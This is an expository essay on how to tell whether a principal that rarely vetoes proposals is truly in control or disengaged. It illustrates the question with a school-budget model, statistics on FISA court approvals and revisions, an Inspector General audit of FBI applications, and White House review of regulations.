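# How to tell a principal in control from a disengaged one when nothing is vetoed

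## What is to be told apart, and why do vetoes vanish in each case?

In many institutions one party, the proposer, drafts proposals and another, the principal, decides whether they take effect. Residents vote on a school board's budget, a court may strike down an agency's regulation, a manager signs off a subordinate's plan, and a person approves an AI system's next action. A veto, in the broad sense, is any formal refusal, whether a majority "no" vote at the polls or a president's rejection of a bill.

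Some principals hardly ever refuse anything. Suppose residents have passed the school budget every year for twenty years. The board may know how much the residents will accept and never ask for more, the residents may vote yes without reading the budget, or the board may have spent those years teaching them to want whatever it wants to spend. The voting record looks the same in all three cases, but the residents have some control over the budget only if the board is limiting its requests to what they will accept.

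### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of holding back in 1937 and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office, who was asked in private how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Office to change course, which implied that the public had very little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked his own daily work. Officials constantly asked themselves how Parliament or the public would take a move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to reverse themselves. Friedrich also gave a graver example, in which the public's expected refusal shaped policy although the public had refused nothing. Before the First World War, Lord Grey hesitated to make Britain's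 position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced its readiness to fight beside France and Russia.

Friedrich's formal statement of the rule is narrower than these stories. Friedrich holds that if an observer can trace one or more reversals of a decision to a particular person or group, that person or group probably has influence throughout the setting. Crowe's Venezuela dispute would be such a reversal. The inference requires at least one reversal, so it doesn't help with a principal who has never refused anything.

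Proposers can learn the limits without being vetoed themselves. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, list four ways in which people form expectations about power: direct experience, the report of a third party, generalisation from similar people, and socialisation into a tradition. They start from the intuition that power becomes less visible as it becomes stable, with fewer open demands, threats and penalties, though they admit others may not share it. They also point out that, under Friedrich's rule, compliance depends on what the weaker party expects the stronger one to do, which may differ from what the stronger one would do. For example, a board may keep trimming its budgets because it expects residents to object, even if they stopped reading the budgets years ago.

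### Control as dependence

To say that the residents control the budget in Friedrich's sense is to make a claim about what the board would have done otherwise. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave claims of this sort a simple form. A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not have done anyway. Dahl measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

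M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Here w is an act by A and x is B's response. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so Dahl's power over whether Jones reads the book is 0.98. He contrasted this case with a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver does so, but the man's power is zero because they would have kept to the right without him.

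Agreement between what one party wants and what another does is therefore weak evidence of control. March (1955) made a related point in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*. If the premiers of Hungary and Romania seem to act in step, that alone does not show that either influences the other, since a third party may be directing both.

Dahl's original measure is hard to apply to a silent principal. It compares B's behaviour when A acts with B's behaviour when A does not, but a principal who approves everything does the same thing every time, so there is no contrast to measure. Dahl also required A's act to come before B's response, whereas approval comes after the proposal. A spoken threat of veto, which Dahl listed among the means open to a president, would meet this requirement, but silence would not. In *Some questions about the concept of power*,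 Nagel (1968) objected that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. When a principal never refuses, the measure therefore misses both the principal's influence over a proposer who anticipates its reactions and the influence the proposer gains by manipulating what the principal is told.

Dahl later changed the definition. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, reports that the 1976 edition of Dahl's textbook put A's preferences where A's act had been, in response to a 1975 book by Nagel, who had been Dahl's student. The main advantage, in Dahl's own view, was that the new definition made it easier to take account of Friedrich's rule. Applied to proposals, the comparison becomes:

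control = P(proposer offers x, given the principal's actual preferences) − P(proposer offers x, given different preferences)

The principal controls the proposals to the extent that they would have been different if it had wanted something different. It can have this control without ever refusing a proposal. Dahl's other condition, that there be a connection between the two parties, still applies, so the proposer must have some way of finding out what the principal wants in order to anticipate its objections.

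### The conditions defined

Under anticipatory control, proposals depend on the principal's preferences because the proposer foresees how the principal would react. A board under anticipatory control submits a smaller budget than it would like because it expects the residents to object. The larger budget it would otherwise have submitted is the baseline proposal, and often nobody outside the board sees it.

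Inattention means that the principal approves proposals without examining them well enough to notice what she would object to. It need not come from laziness. *Formal and Real Authority*, an economic analysis of delegation, describes a principal who oversees so many activities that she has little time to learn about any of them, so she endorses many projects that are not the best available. She still has formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority has passed to the subordinate. Rubber-stamping can even be sensible, because a principal who knows little about the alternatives may fear picking a worse one.

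In capture the principal does examine the proposals, but it judges them by preferences or information that the proposer has shaped. Dahl illustrates this with the imaginary XYZ Corporation. Its president appears to run the firm, because he announces policies and the top officials comply at once. Then an investigator discovers that the head of the sales department had first proposed every one of those policies to him. Two years earlier, March had noticed the same complication, that a congressman's own earlier activities might have induced the presidential announcement that seems to influence him, but he set it aside for the moment. The order of events reveals capture at XYZ because the proposals came before the president's wishes, whereas under anticipatory control they would have followed them.

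Capture need not be harmful. The social theorist Steven Lukes, whose "third face" of power covers influence over what people want, at first included harm to the weaker party's interests in his definition of power. By Baldwin's account, he later conceded that this was a mistake, citing teaching, parenting and seat belts. A school board that talks residents into a worthwhile building programme has shaped the preferences by which they judge its budget. The residents may be better off as a result, but that doesn't show that they control the board.

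The proposer may also share the principal's preferences, and then it has no need to anticipate a veto. *Power and Luck* (2012) recounts an argument by the political theorist Brian Barry, who calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. A principal whose proposer happens to agree with it is lucky in Barry's sense. It may also be powerful, but while the agreement lasts it has no opposition to overcome and so no chance to show its power.

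A proposer who agrees with the principal by coincidence differs, though, from one who has adopted the principal's wishes as its own aim, as a conscientious deputy does. When those wishes change, only the deputy's proposals will change with them, out of loyalty and without any thought of a veto.

The task is to distinguish anticipatory control from disengagement, which can be either inattention or capture. These categories can overlap. If the residents no longer read the budget but the board believes they do, anticipatory control and inattention coexist, and the control will last only as long as the board is mistaken.

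### An example on a line

The standard model of such situations comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which addresses this kind of public vote on spending. The proposer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters reject it, a fallback that the proposer cannot change takes effect, such as zero spending or last year's budget. Cameron and McCarty's *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) presents a simple version in which every policy is a point on a line and each party cares only about how far the outcome is from its ideal point. Let q be the status quo and p the principal's ideal, with p above q. The principal will then accept anything from q to 2p − q. This interval is the acceptable range, which contains the proposals that a principal who understood them would prefer to no change (or, at the two ends,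 would like equally well). A proposal outside it is objectionable.

Let the line measure the increase in the school budget, and treat the residents as a single person. The status quo is 0 and the residents' ideal is 40, so they accept anything from 0 to 80. Increases of 0 and 80 are both 40 points from their ideal, so they are indifferent between the two, and by the usual convention they accept 80.

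Suppose a board's own ideal is 100. If the residents are attentive, the board knows they would reject 100, so it offers 80, the most they will accept. If the residents do not read the budget and the board has noticed, it offers 100 and they approve that too. A board that shares the residents' ideal offers 40. Under capture, the board that wants 100 has persuaded the residents to want it too. They would now accept anything from 0 to 200, and they approve its offer of 100. The board could get the same approval without changing what the residents want by presenting an increase of 100 as though it were 40.

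No one vetoes anything in any of these cases. The case of the attentive residents fits a general result. In the model, vetoes should not occur if everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can learn nothing about the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur.

Vetoes also vanish when rejecting a proposal causes enough trouble. Suppose that rejecting a budget causes delay and confusion that the residents dislike as much as 20 points of distance from their ideal. A refusal would then leave them 60 points worse off than at their ideal, 40 for the missing increase and 20 for the trouble. An increase of 100 is also 60 points from their ideal, which is no worse, so they pass the budget even though they have read it and find it objectionable.

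Presidents may have several reasons not to veto a bill they dislike. In Cameron and McCarty's model, a president who expects the legislature to override a veto signs the bill, because being overridden would leave the president at least slightly worse off. They also mention an argument that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries a norm of deference to Congress kept American presidents from using the veto except to protect the Constitution. Presidents under such a norm could have read every bill closely and still signed many they disliked.

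Defining control as dependence distinguishes cases that look the same from the approvals alone. If the residents had wanted 30 from the start instead of 40, the top of their acceptable range would have been 60 instead of 80. The last column of the table shows what the board would then have proposed.

| Condition | Board's ideal | Residents' ideal when they vote | Proposal | Proposal had they wanted 30 at the outset |
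|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory control | 100 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Inattention that the board has noticed | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Shared preferences | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40, or 30 from a loyal board |
| Capture | 100 | 100, formerly 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Attention, with a veto that costs 20 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 80 |

Under anticipatory control, the proposal falls by 20 when the ideal falls by 10, because the limit is twice the ideal. Under inattention and capture, the proposal doesn't change. With a costly veto, the proposal is 100, the same as for inattentive residents, but the residents retain some control because the board would have lowered it to 80 if they had wanted less. The coincidental ally's proposal stays at 40 even though the residents are attentive and their veto works. The veto would constrain the ally only if the residents' ideal fell below 20, because 40 would then exceed the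 limit.

### What a veto secures

The residents who receive 80 are in control by the definition above, but they are 40 points from their ideal, just as they would have been with no increase. Their veto has spared them the increase of 100, which would have been worse for them than no increase, but only the board has gained over the status quo.

How much influence the residents have depends largely on how influence is defined. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares several formal definitions and finds that March's rests on the ability to restrict outcomes. By that definition the residents have considerable influence, because they have ruled out every increase above 80. A veto keeps proposals within the acceptable range but does not bring them to the principal's ideal, and a principal who expected it to do so could mistake a working veto for a broken one.

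The residents would not do better by refusing 80 and waiting for a second offer. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that, with full information, repeated offers lead to the same outcome as a single offer. In the last round the board offers 80, because the residents are indifferent between 80 and the status quo. One round earlier, the residents know that refusing will only bring them that offer, which is worth no more to them than the status quo, so they gain nothing by refusing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, however patient either side is. The result depends on the board knowing the residents' preferences exactly.

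The fallback matters more than persistence. Romer and Rosenthal show that the worse the status quo is for voters, the more the proposer gains from being the only one who can make proposals. If rejecting the budget meant a cut of 20, the top of the acceptable range would move from 80 to 100, and attentive residents who could veto the budget would still approve the board's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. This is because a board that must ask for everything can make voters choose between its proposal and no spending at all.

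To move the proposal from 80 to 40, the residents need some other power over the board. Competition over proposals or a right to amend the budget would be enough. Romer and Rosenthal trace the board's advantage to its monopoly over proposals, and contrast it with the textbook election, in which two candidates compete and each does best by offering what the middle voter wants. Without competition or a right to amend, the residents could instruct the board to propose 40, but an instruction binds only a board that feels obliged to follow it or fears the consequences of ignoring it. There can be many other sources of influence. Dahl's list of a president's resources for influencing a senator includes patronage, popularity with voters and personal charm alongside the constitutional veto.

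In the example, lowering its offer from 80 to 40 takes the board from 20 points short of its own ideal to 60 points short, so a reward must be worth more than 40 points to the board before it will offer the residents what they want. The threat of replacement at the next election works the same way if the board members value their seats at least that much and expect the residents to notice the difference between 40 and 80.

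## What does a near-zero veto count show by itself?

In the school-budget example, the residents approved everything whether or not they were in control. Real principals usually refuse a proposal occasionally, and both their critics and their defenders cite how rarely this happens as evidence. A little algebra shows how much can be inferred from the refusal rate.

### One number and three unknowns

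How often a principal vetoes depends on three things. Let π be the share of proposals that are objectionable. Let d be the detection rate, which is the share of objectionable proposals that the principal refuses, and let f be the share of acceptable proposals that it refuses by mistake. The veto rate v is then

v = πd + (1 − π)f

The term πd covers the objectionable proposals the principal catches, and (1 − π)f covers the acceptable ones it wrongly turns down. Anyone with the record of decisions can calculate v, but v alone is not enough to determine π, d and f.

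Suppose a principal has decided 1,000 proposals and vetoed 4, so v is 0.4%. We assume for now that it never refuses an acceptable proposal, so f is zero. Then π and d can have any values that multiply to 0.004, and the number of objectionable proposals it approves can be almost anything.

| Objectionable share (π) | Detection rate (d) | Objectionable proposals | Vetoed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
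| 0.4% | 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 2% | 200 | 4 | 196 |
| 100% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 4 | 996 |

Suppose two principals each review 1,000 proposals and veto four. The careful principal receives 5 objectionable proposals (0.5%) and catches 80% of them, so one gets through. The careless principal receives 200 (20%) and catches 2%, so 196 get through. The careful principal's proposers rarely step outside the acceptable range, but we can't tell from the veto count whether they fear a veto or want what the principal wants.

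Mistaken vetoes make a near-zero count even harder to interpret. A principal who read nothing and vetoed proposals at random could also veto about 4 in 1,000, however many of them were objectionable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

P(careful | 4 vetoes) / P(careless | 4 vetoes) = [P(careful) / P(careless)] × [P(4 vetoes | careful) / P(4 vetoes | careless)]

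Each proposal has a 0.4% chance of a veto under either hypothesis. If the decisions are independent, the chance of exactly 4 vetoes in 1,000 proposals is therefore about 20% under both, and the last fraction equals one. Someone who thought beforehand that the principal was three times as likely to be careful as careless should still think so after seeing the count. A longer record wouldn't help, because 40 vetoes in 10,000 proposals would also be equally probable under both hypotheses.

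A near-zero veto count rules out the combination of many objectionable proposals and good detection. If 20% of the proposals were objectionable and the principal caught 80% of them, it would veto about 160 in 1,000, and a count of 4 would be almost impossible. A short record rules out less. Even if residents had a 14% chance of rejecting each year's school budget, they would pass twenty in a row about one time in twenty.

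Capture adds a difficulty because π depends on which preferences define "objectionable". The captured residents find none of the board's budgets objectionable, so π is zero by their current preferences. By their earlier preferences, every budget is objectionable, so π is 100% and d is zero.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The most debated near-zero veto count is that of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether federal agencies may wiretap or search people they suspect of being, or working for, a foreign power. Congress created the court in 1978, and its eleven federal district judges take weekly turns on duty. The proceedings are *ex parte* (the judge hears only the government), and the target normally never learns of the application. Here the government is the proposer and the court is the principal. An objectionable application is one that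 a judge who knew the facts would find legally insufficient, for instance because it doesn't show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign agent.

Between 1979 and 2012 the agencies submitted 33,900 applications and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics in Congress, the press and the law schools took the figure as a sign that the court was a rubber stamp. By the identity above, very different courts could produce the same figure. If the judges caught 80% of insufficient applications, they received about 14 and approved 3 of them. If they caught 1%, they received 1,100 and approved 1,089.

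Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that the approval rate is no evidence of neglect, because the agencies choose which requests to file. An application takes time, and losing embarrasses lawyers who must face the same judges again, so the government will not file a request if it can predict that it would fail. In an ordinary lawsuit, the parties often settle when both can foresee the verdict. The government has nobody to settle with here, so its only alternative to filing is to do without the warrant.

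The government is unusually well placed to predict how the judges will rule. It has made tens of thousands of requests, and the judges commonly indicate how they mean to rule before an application is final. Clarke thinks these early signals explain why the approval rate is close to 100% and not merely high. Without them, the government might reasonably file requests with an 80% chance of success, and a fifth of those would fail. Instead, its lawyers use the signals to fix a weak request, or drop it if it is hopeless.

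This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applied to litigation, and Weingast and Moran made a similar argument about why Congress so rarely holds oversight hearings. Clarke supports it with figures from other one-sided proceedings:

| Requests | Period | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence surveillance | 1979–2012 | 33,900 | 99.97% |
| Ordinary criminal wiretaps | 1968–2012 | 50,419 | 99.93% |
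| Search warrants with delayed notice to the target | year to September 2008 | 763 | 99.6% |
| Re-examination of a patent | since 1981 | 12,874 | 92% |

Clarke uses the comparison to argue against two rival explanations. James Carr, a former judge of the court, had written that the government wins because the legal standard is low. Clarke replies that approval should then be less common where the government must meet a higher standard, such as when it asks both to search and to delay telling the target. Others blamed the court's mostly Republican-appointed judges, but the judges who rule on ordinary wiretaps are politically far more mixed and also approve nearly everything.

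The table shows that the secret court is not unusual. It doesn't show that any of these judges are attentive. They could all be rubber stamps, an objection that Clarke calls credible. Ordinary wiretaps also have a later check that intelligence wiretaps mostly lack. Prosecutors usually want to use the recordings at trial, and the defendant can then ask the judge to exclude them. Defendants, who have every reason to look for a defect, therefore examine at least some of the approved applications.

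A lax court would also receive few losing requests, because it would reject few. So Clarke's argument leaves the approval rate as evidence neither for nor against the court. Clarke agrees, concluding that people should care about the substance of what the court approves rather than how often it approves.

Once proposers adjust to the reviewer, the veto rate can even mislead about the direction of change. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of objectionable applications falls in a straight line from 20%, when the court catches none of them, to zero, when it catches all of them. Then π = 0.2(1 − d), and with f still at zero the veto rate is

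v = 0.2d(1 − d)

The veto rate peaks at 5% when the court catches half of the objectionable applications, and falls towards zero as the court catches more or fewer of them. A court that catches 2% and a court that catches 98% both veto about 4 applications in 1,000, but the lax court lets through about 192 objectionable applications per 1,000 and the strict court almost none. A rise in the veto rate could therefore mean that a lax court has become stricter or that a strict one has become laxer.

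### Revisions and withdrawals

The count of 11 denials leaves out most of what passes between the court and the government. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to Congress. The government normally submits a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses. The lawyer then passes the judge's preliminary view to the government, which can add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. The Attorney General's annual statistics, the source of the 99% figure, cover only final applications. Before filing, according to Walton, the government alters many drafts and withholds others entirely, often after learning that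 a judge would not approve them.

From July to September 2013 the court kept its own tally. Walton reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government supplied or to the powers the court granted. The tally excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton believed the three months were typical but warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a "judgment call."

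Such changes are better evidence than vetoes because they come closer to the definition of control as dependence. An observer with both the draft and the final order can see what the government asked for before it knew the judge's opinion and what it accepted afterwards. The lawyers already had the court in mind when they wrote the draft, so it isn't quite the baseline proposal. Comparing it with the final order therefore tends to understate the court's influence, unless the lawyers asked for more than they wanted so that the judge would have something to trim. Changes and withdrawals made at the court's insistence also provide the reversals that Friedrich's rule requires.

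Applying the identity to drafts, with any objection by the court counted as a refusal, makes the gain more precise. If v is 24.4% and f is zero, neither π nor d can be below 24.4%, because each is at most one and their product is 0.244. This rules out a detection rate of 2%. But f is probably not zero, since a judge may also improve a draft that was already lawful. Without that assumption, the figure shows only that the court objects to at least 24.4% of the objectionable drafts or at least 24.4% of the acceptable ones. Somebody is reading the drafts, but the objections need not be to the ones that deserve them.

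We also don't know how many objectionable drafts the court missed. Suppose it changes 244 drafts in 1,000 and every change corrects something objectionable. It misses 6 objectionable drafts if there were 250 in total, and 356 if there were 600.

Commentators read Walton's figure in opposite ways. In *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013), Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, wrote that the court "bounces" a quarter of the government's applications. Brenner also pointed to a footnote in which Walton noted that judges had refused only 5 of 13,593 ordinary wiretap requests from 2008 to 2012, which made the secret court look tougher than the ordinary ones. Over the longer periods in Clarke's data, however, the secret court refused a smaller share of requests than ordinary courts did. With refusals this rare, the choice of years can decide which court seems stricter.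 A fairer test would compare revision rates, but Brenner noted that nobody had reported how often judges change ordinary warrants before granting them.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the figure was "practically useless" without a better idea of what kind of pushback it reflected. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that the letters could also support a charge that the court cooperated too closely with the government's lawyers. Walton had described daily telephone calls between the two staffs and meetings up to two or three times a week. The government learns from these contacts what the judges will refuse, which is how anticipatory control works, but the court's staff may also come to see applications as the government does, which would be capture.

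### Two ways of counting the same year

Since a 2015 reform, the courts have had to publish their own figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it, in draft or final form, after learning that the court would not grant it as proposed. It also counts changes that the court prompted at the draft stage. The Justice Department's older count covers only final applications.

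The Justice Department (2026) gave both counts for 2025 in one letter, and they differ widely. The government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or physical searches. Of the 250 that involved electronic surveillance, the government withdrew none, and the court approved all of them and modified 8. By the courts' method, there were 257 proposals, of which the judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The same year can therefore be cited as an example of a court that approves everything or of one that changes or refuses 39% of what it receives.

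| Year (courts' count) | Decisions | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (79%) | 339 (19%) | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71%) | 391 (24%) | 50 | 26 |
| 2024 | 354 | 267 (75%) | 72 (20%) | 15 | 0 |
| 2025, surveillance and searches only | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 (32%) | 15 | 3 |

James Boasberg, a former presiding judge who served on the court from 2014 to 2021, gave a similar figure at a privacy conference in March 2026. He said the government has to modify about 20% of applications before the court approves them (Swift, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, 2026). He said judges ask, for example, how the agents know that the target, and not his wife, will use a certain computer, or that a contact was not innocent. A judge could hardly think of such questions about the evidence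 without having read the application.

The new count also produced false alarms. EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017), from a privacy advocacy group, announced that the court had denied more applications in 2016 than in the previous 36 years, but the older figures had not counted applications withdrawn after a warning as denials. A year later the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 26 full denials for 2017, and some journalists called it a record. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national security blog, objected that the new measure was only two and a half years old. On the only measure with a long history, the court had denied none of that year's 1,349 final applications, though it had modified 154. FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018) noted that the Department counted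 less than half as many modifications for 2017 as the courts did. A sudden rise in a principal's refusals may therefore reflect only a change in how refusals are defined.

The 2015 reform also directed the court to consider appointing an outside adviser when an application raises a new or important legal question. Three times in 2017, the government learned that the court was considering such an appointment and dropped a proposal or changed it so that the question no longer arose. In one case, according to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), it withdrew the entire application. The government changed its requests in anticipation of closer scrutiny, before any adviser had argued against them. It may have been trying to avoid the delay that scrutiny would bring, rather than a refusal.

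"Modified" can mean that a judge shortened the period of surveillance, redefined its target, tightened the rules on what the agency may do with the information, or just added a duty to report back to the court. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leaves out cases in which the court's questions led the government only to add facts to its application, but Walton's 24.4% included changes to the information supplied. His figure and the later ones therefore measure different things, and their closeness may be partly a coincidence.

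In every set of figures, most applications went through unchanged. Clarke points out that even if the court would have refused every request it altered in 2013, more than three-quarters would still have passed as they were. Those applications may have been sound because their drafters knew what the judges required, or the judges may have missed their flaws. A falling revision rate could likewise mean that the drafters had learned what the reviewers required or that the reviewers had grown tired. A proposer who anticipated the reviewers perfectly would never need to revise anything.

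### Checking what the court approved

Re-examining even a small sample of the approved proposals can be far more informative than the full count of vetoes. In the example of 1,000 proposals, the principal approved 996. If the principal is careful, one of the 996 is objectionable, and a random sample of 29 will contain no objectionable proposals 97% of the time. If it is careless, 196 are objectionable, and such a sample will be clean less than 0.2% of the time. A clean sample would therefore shift the odds towards the careful principal by a factor of more than 500, whereas the 4 vetoes didn't shift them at all. This works only if the reviewers of the sample can recognise an objectionable proposal.

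The Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, has examined a sample of exactly this size. In December 2019 the office reported significant errors or omissions in all four of the FBI's applications to monitor one American during its "Crossfire Hurricane" investigation. It then checked whether other applications had similar faults. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) describes a review of 29 court-approved applications from eight field offices, all concerning Americans.

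FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in an application. The Bureau adopted the rules in 2001, after the court complained about errors in the FBI's applications. The auditors compared each application with its file. The FBI could not find the original files for 4 of the 29 applications, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 in each. They did not judge how serious the problems were or whether they would have affected the court's decision, and they did not search for evidence outside the files.

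The Department replied in August 2020 that only two of the problems were material, one misstatement and one omission, as Schulz reported in *Justice Department Releases Its Review of FISA Applications Examined by Inspector General* (2020). The Justice Department's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* added that neither invalidated the court's authorisation and that all 29 applications contained sufficient basis for probable cause. Many of the other errors were small. According to Lawfare's account of the Department's filing, 29 of the 63 non-material errors or unsupported facts in the first 14 applications were typing errors or date discrepancies.

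The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the numbers later grew, and that the Department eventually told the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The Department considered 4 of them material, spread over three applications, and maintained that none undermined probable cause. In one, the FBI wrote that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target said so to provoke a response from law enforcement. Another application described support for a group when the evidence showed support for a cause. The auditors also found 209 further claims whose supporting documents were missing from the files, although the FBI later found the documents elsewhere.

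How much we can infer from this about the court depends on what makes an application objectionable. If any material error is enough, 3 of the 29 were objectionable, and the judges approved all three. If the error must be one that would have changed the decision, none of the applications was objectionable, according to the Department. But the same office drafts the applications, files them with the court and decides whether its own errors are material.

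Even if the sample contained no objectionable applications, a substantial share of all approved applications could still be objectionable. If 10% were, a random sample of 29 would contain none about one time in twenty. The auditors also chose their sample by judgement rather than at random, so neither the 3 nor the zero supports a reliable estimate for the thousands of other applications the court approved in those years.

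The audit also doesn't show that the judges were careless. They rely on the government's declaration that its facts are sound. A judge can ask how the agents know that the target will use the computer, but has to take the answer largely on trust. Even a judge who read every word of an application could not tell that a sentence misreported a document in the FBI's files. The same court could therefore catch most weak arguments and almost no false facts. The Inspector General concluded in 2019 that the incomplete and inaccurate information in the four Crossfire Hurricane applications affected the court's ability to evaluate probable cause in a meaningful way.

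## Do the proposals follow what the principal wants?

An audit of approved proposals can reveal faults the principal missed, but not whether the proposals depended on the principal's wishes. To find that out, an observer has to compare the proposals with what the principal wants and with what the proposer would have offered if it had expected no objection.

### The content test

The observer first records the principal's positions on specific items, before the proposer drafts anything. For example, residents might say how much they would spend on salaries, buildings and buses. If the observer asks only after they have read the budget, their answers may repeat it. Even early answers are of little use if the board has spent years shaping them, and checking for that requires a separate test.

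The observer then estimates the baseline proposal, sets aside every item on which it agrees with the principal's position, and scores the remaining items by how far the actual proposal has moved from the baseline towards the principal:

score = (b − x) / (b − p)

Here b is the baseline, x is the proposal and p is the principal's position. A score of 0 means the proposer offered what it would have offered anyway, and a score of 1 means it offered exactly what the principal wants. In the school-budget example, the board wants an increase of 100, the attentive residents want 40, and the board offers 80. The score is 20/60, or one third. It is below 1 because a veto only keeps proposals within the range the residents would accept.

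If the baseline equals the principal's position, the formula divides by zero. This is appropriate, because the proposer would have offered the same thing whether or not it cared what the principal thought. Suppose a budget has 100 items, and the board and the residents agree about 80 of them. A board that ignores the residents still matches their wishes on 80% of the items, and one that gives way on half of the disputed items matches them on 90%. Both figures are high enough to look like obedience, but on the disputed items alone they are 0% and 50%.

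The baseline is the hardest part to establish. An early draft can stand in for it, as in the surveillance court's tally of revisions, but a proposer can inflate a draft. If the board first requests 120 and then lowers the request to 80, its score rises from one third to one half, although the residents are no better off. Another method is to use similar proposers who face no veto, such as school boards that can set a budget without a public vote, but this works only if those boards want the same things as the board being studied.

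### Level and movement

A high score shows that proposals closely match the principal's positions in level, which can happen without any control. Suppose a board happens to want 40, as its residents do, but an observer assumes the board wants 100 because neighbouring boards do. If the board offers 40, the observer gives it a perfect score of 1, even though it would have made the same offer anyway.

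Low scores can also mislead. If attentive residents wanted 50 instead of 40, the top of their acceptable range would be 100. The board would offer its own ideal and score 0, although its offer would have been lower if the residents had wanted less. If the residents were just as attentive but wanted 20, the same board would offer 40 and score three quarters.

A match in movement is better evidence. It means that proposals shift when the principal's positions differ, which is what control as dependence requires. If the proposer offers x to a principal who wants p, and x′ to a principal who wants p′, then

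movement = (x − x′) / (p − p′)

The table shows both measures for the earlier example, using the offers the board would make to residents who want 40 and to residents who had wanted 30 from the start.

| Condition | Level score | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory control | 1/3 | 2 |
| Inattention that the board has noticed | 0 | 0 |
| Shared preferences | undefined | 0, or 1 for a loyal board |
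| Capture, judged by the residents' earlier position | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, with a veto that costs 20 | 0 | 2 |

Checking whether the proposals change as residents' preferences change can distinguish residents who read the budget but find a veto too burdensome from those who never read it, which the level score can't do.

But the same residents can't want 40 and 30 at once, so an observer has to compare different towns, or the same town before and after a change of mind. Something else may then explain the difference in proposals. A town that wants low spending will tend to elect thrifty board members, who would propose a small budget even if nobody were going to read it. The residents would have some control over the budget, but through the election rather than the board's fear of a veto.

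### White House review of regulations

American presidents influence regulation in both of these ways. A president who wants fewer regulations can appoint agency heads who agree, and can also have the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) review the rules that agencies draft. OIRA has no formal veto, but it can send a rule back for changes or delay it indefinitely. If agencies write fewer rules under such a president, this may be because they fear the review or because their new heads don't want the rules.

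Acs and Cameron, in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (2013), separated the two explanations by comparing agencies with independent regulatory commissions. During the years they studied, the president appointed the commissions' members, but OIRA could not review their rules. A change in both agencies and commissions points to appointments, and a change only in the agencies points to review.

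The study covered 18 executive agencies and 7 commissions from 1995 to 2010, under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and, briefly, Barack Obama. For each two-year Congress, Acs and Cameron counted the new rules that each body began, separating "economically significant" rules, which cost the economy roughly $100 million a year or more, from smaller ones. They also calculated each agency's audit rate, the share of its major rules that OIRA chose to review. Their baseline was a statistical prediction of how many rules a body would begin, given its output over the previous ten years, its ideological leaning and the party in power.

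Under Bush, OIRA clearly singled out left-leaning agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for heavy review. If agencies had held back because they expected this, they should have begun fewer large rules. Acs and Cameron found no evidence of this "chilling effect". They did find fewer small rules under Bush, but the commissions, whose rules OIRA couldn't review, had also cut back on small rules. They therefore attributed the fall to Bush's appointees.

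A fall in small rules due to appointments is still presidential control under the definition of control as dependence, because a different president would have appointed different people. It is a case of shared preferences rather than anticipatory control, because the appointees themselves wanted fewer rules.

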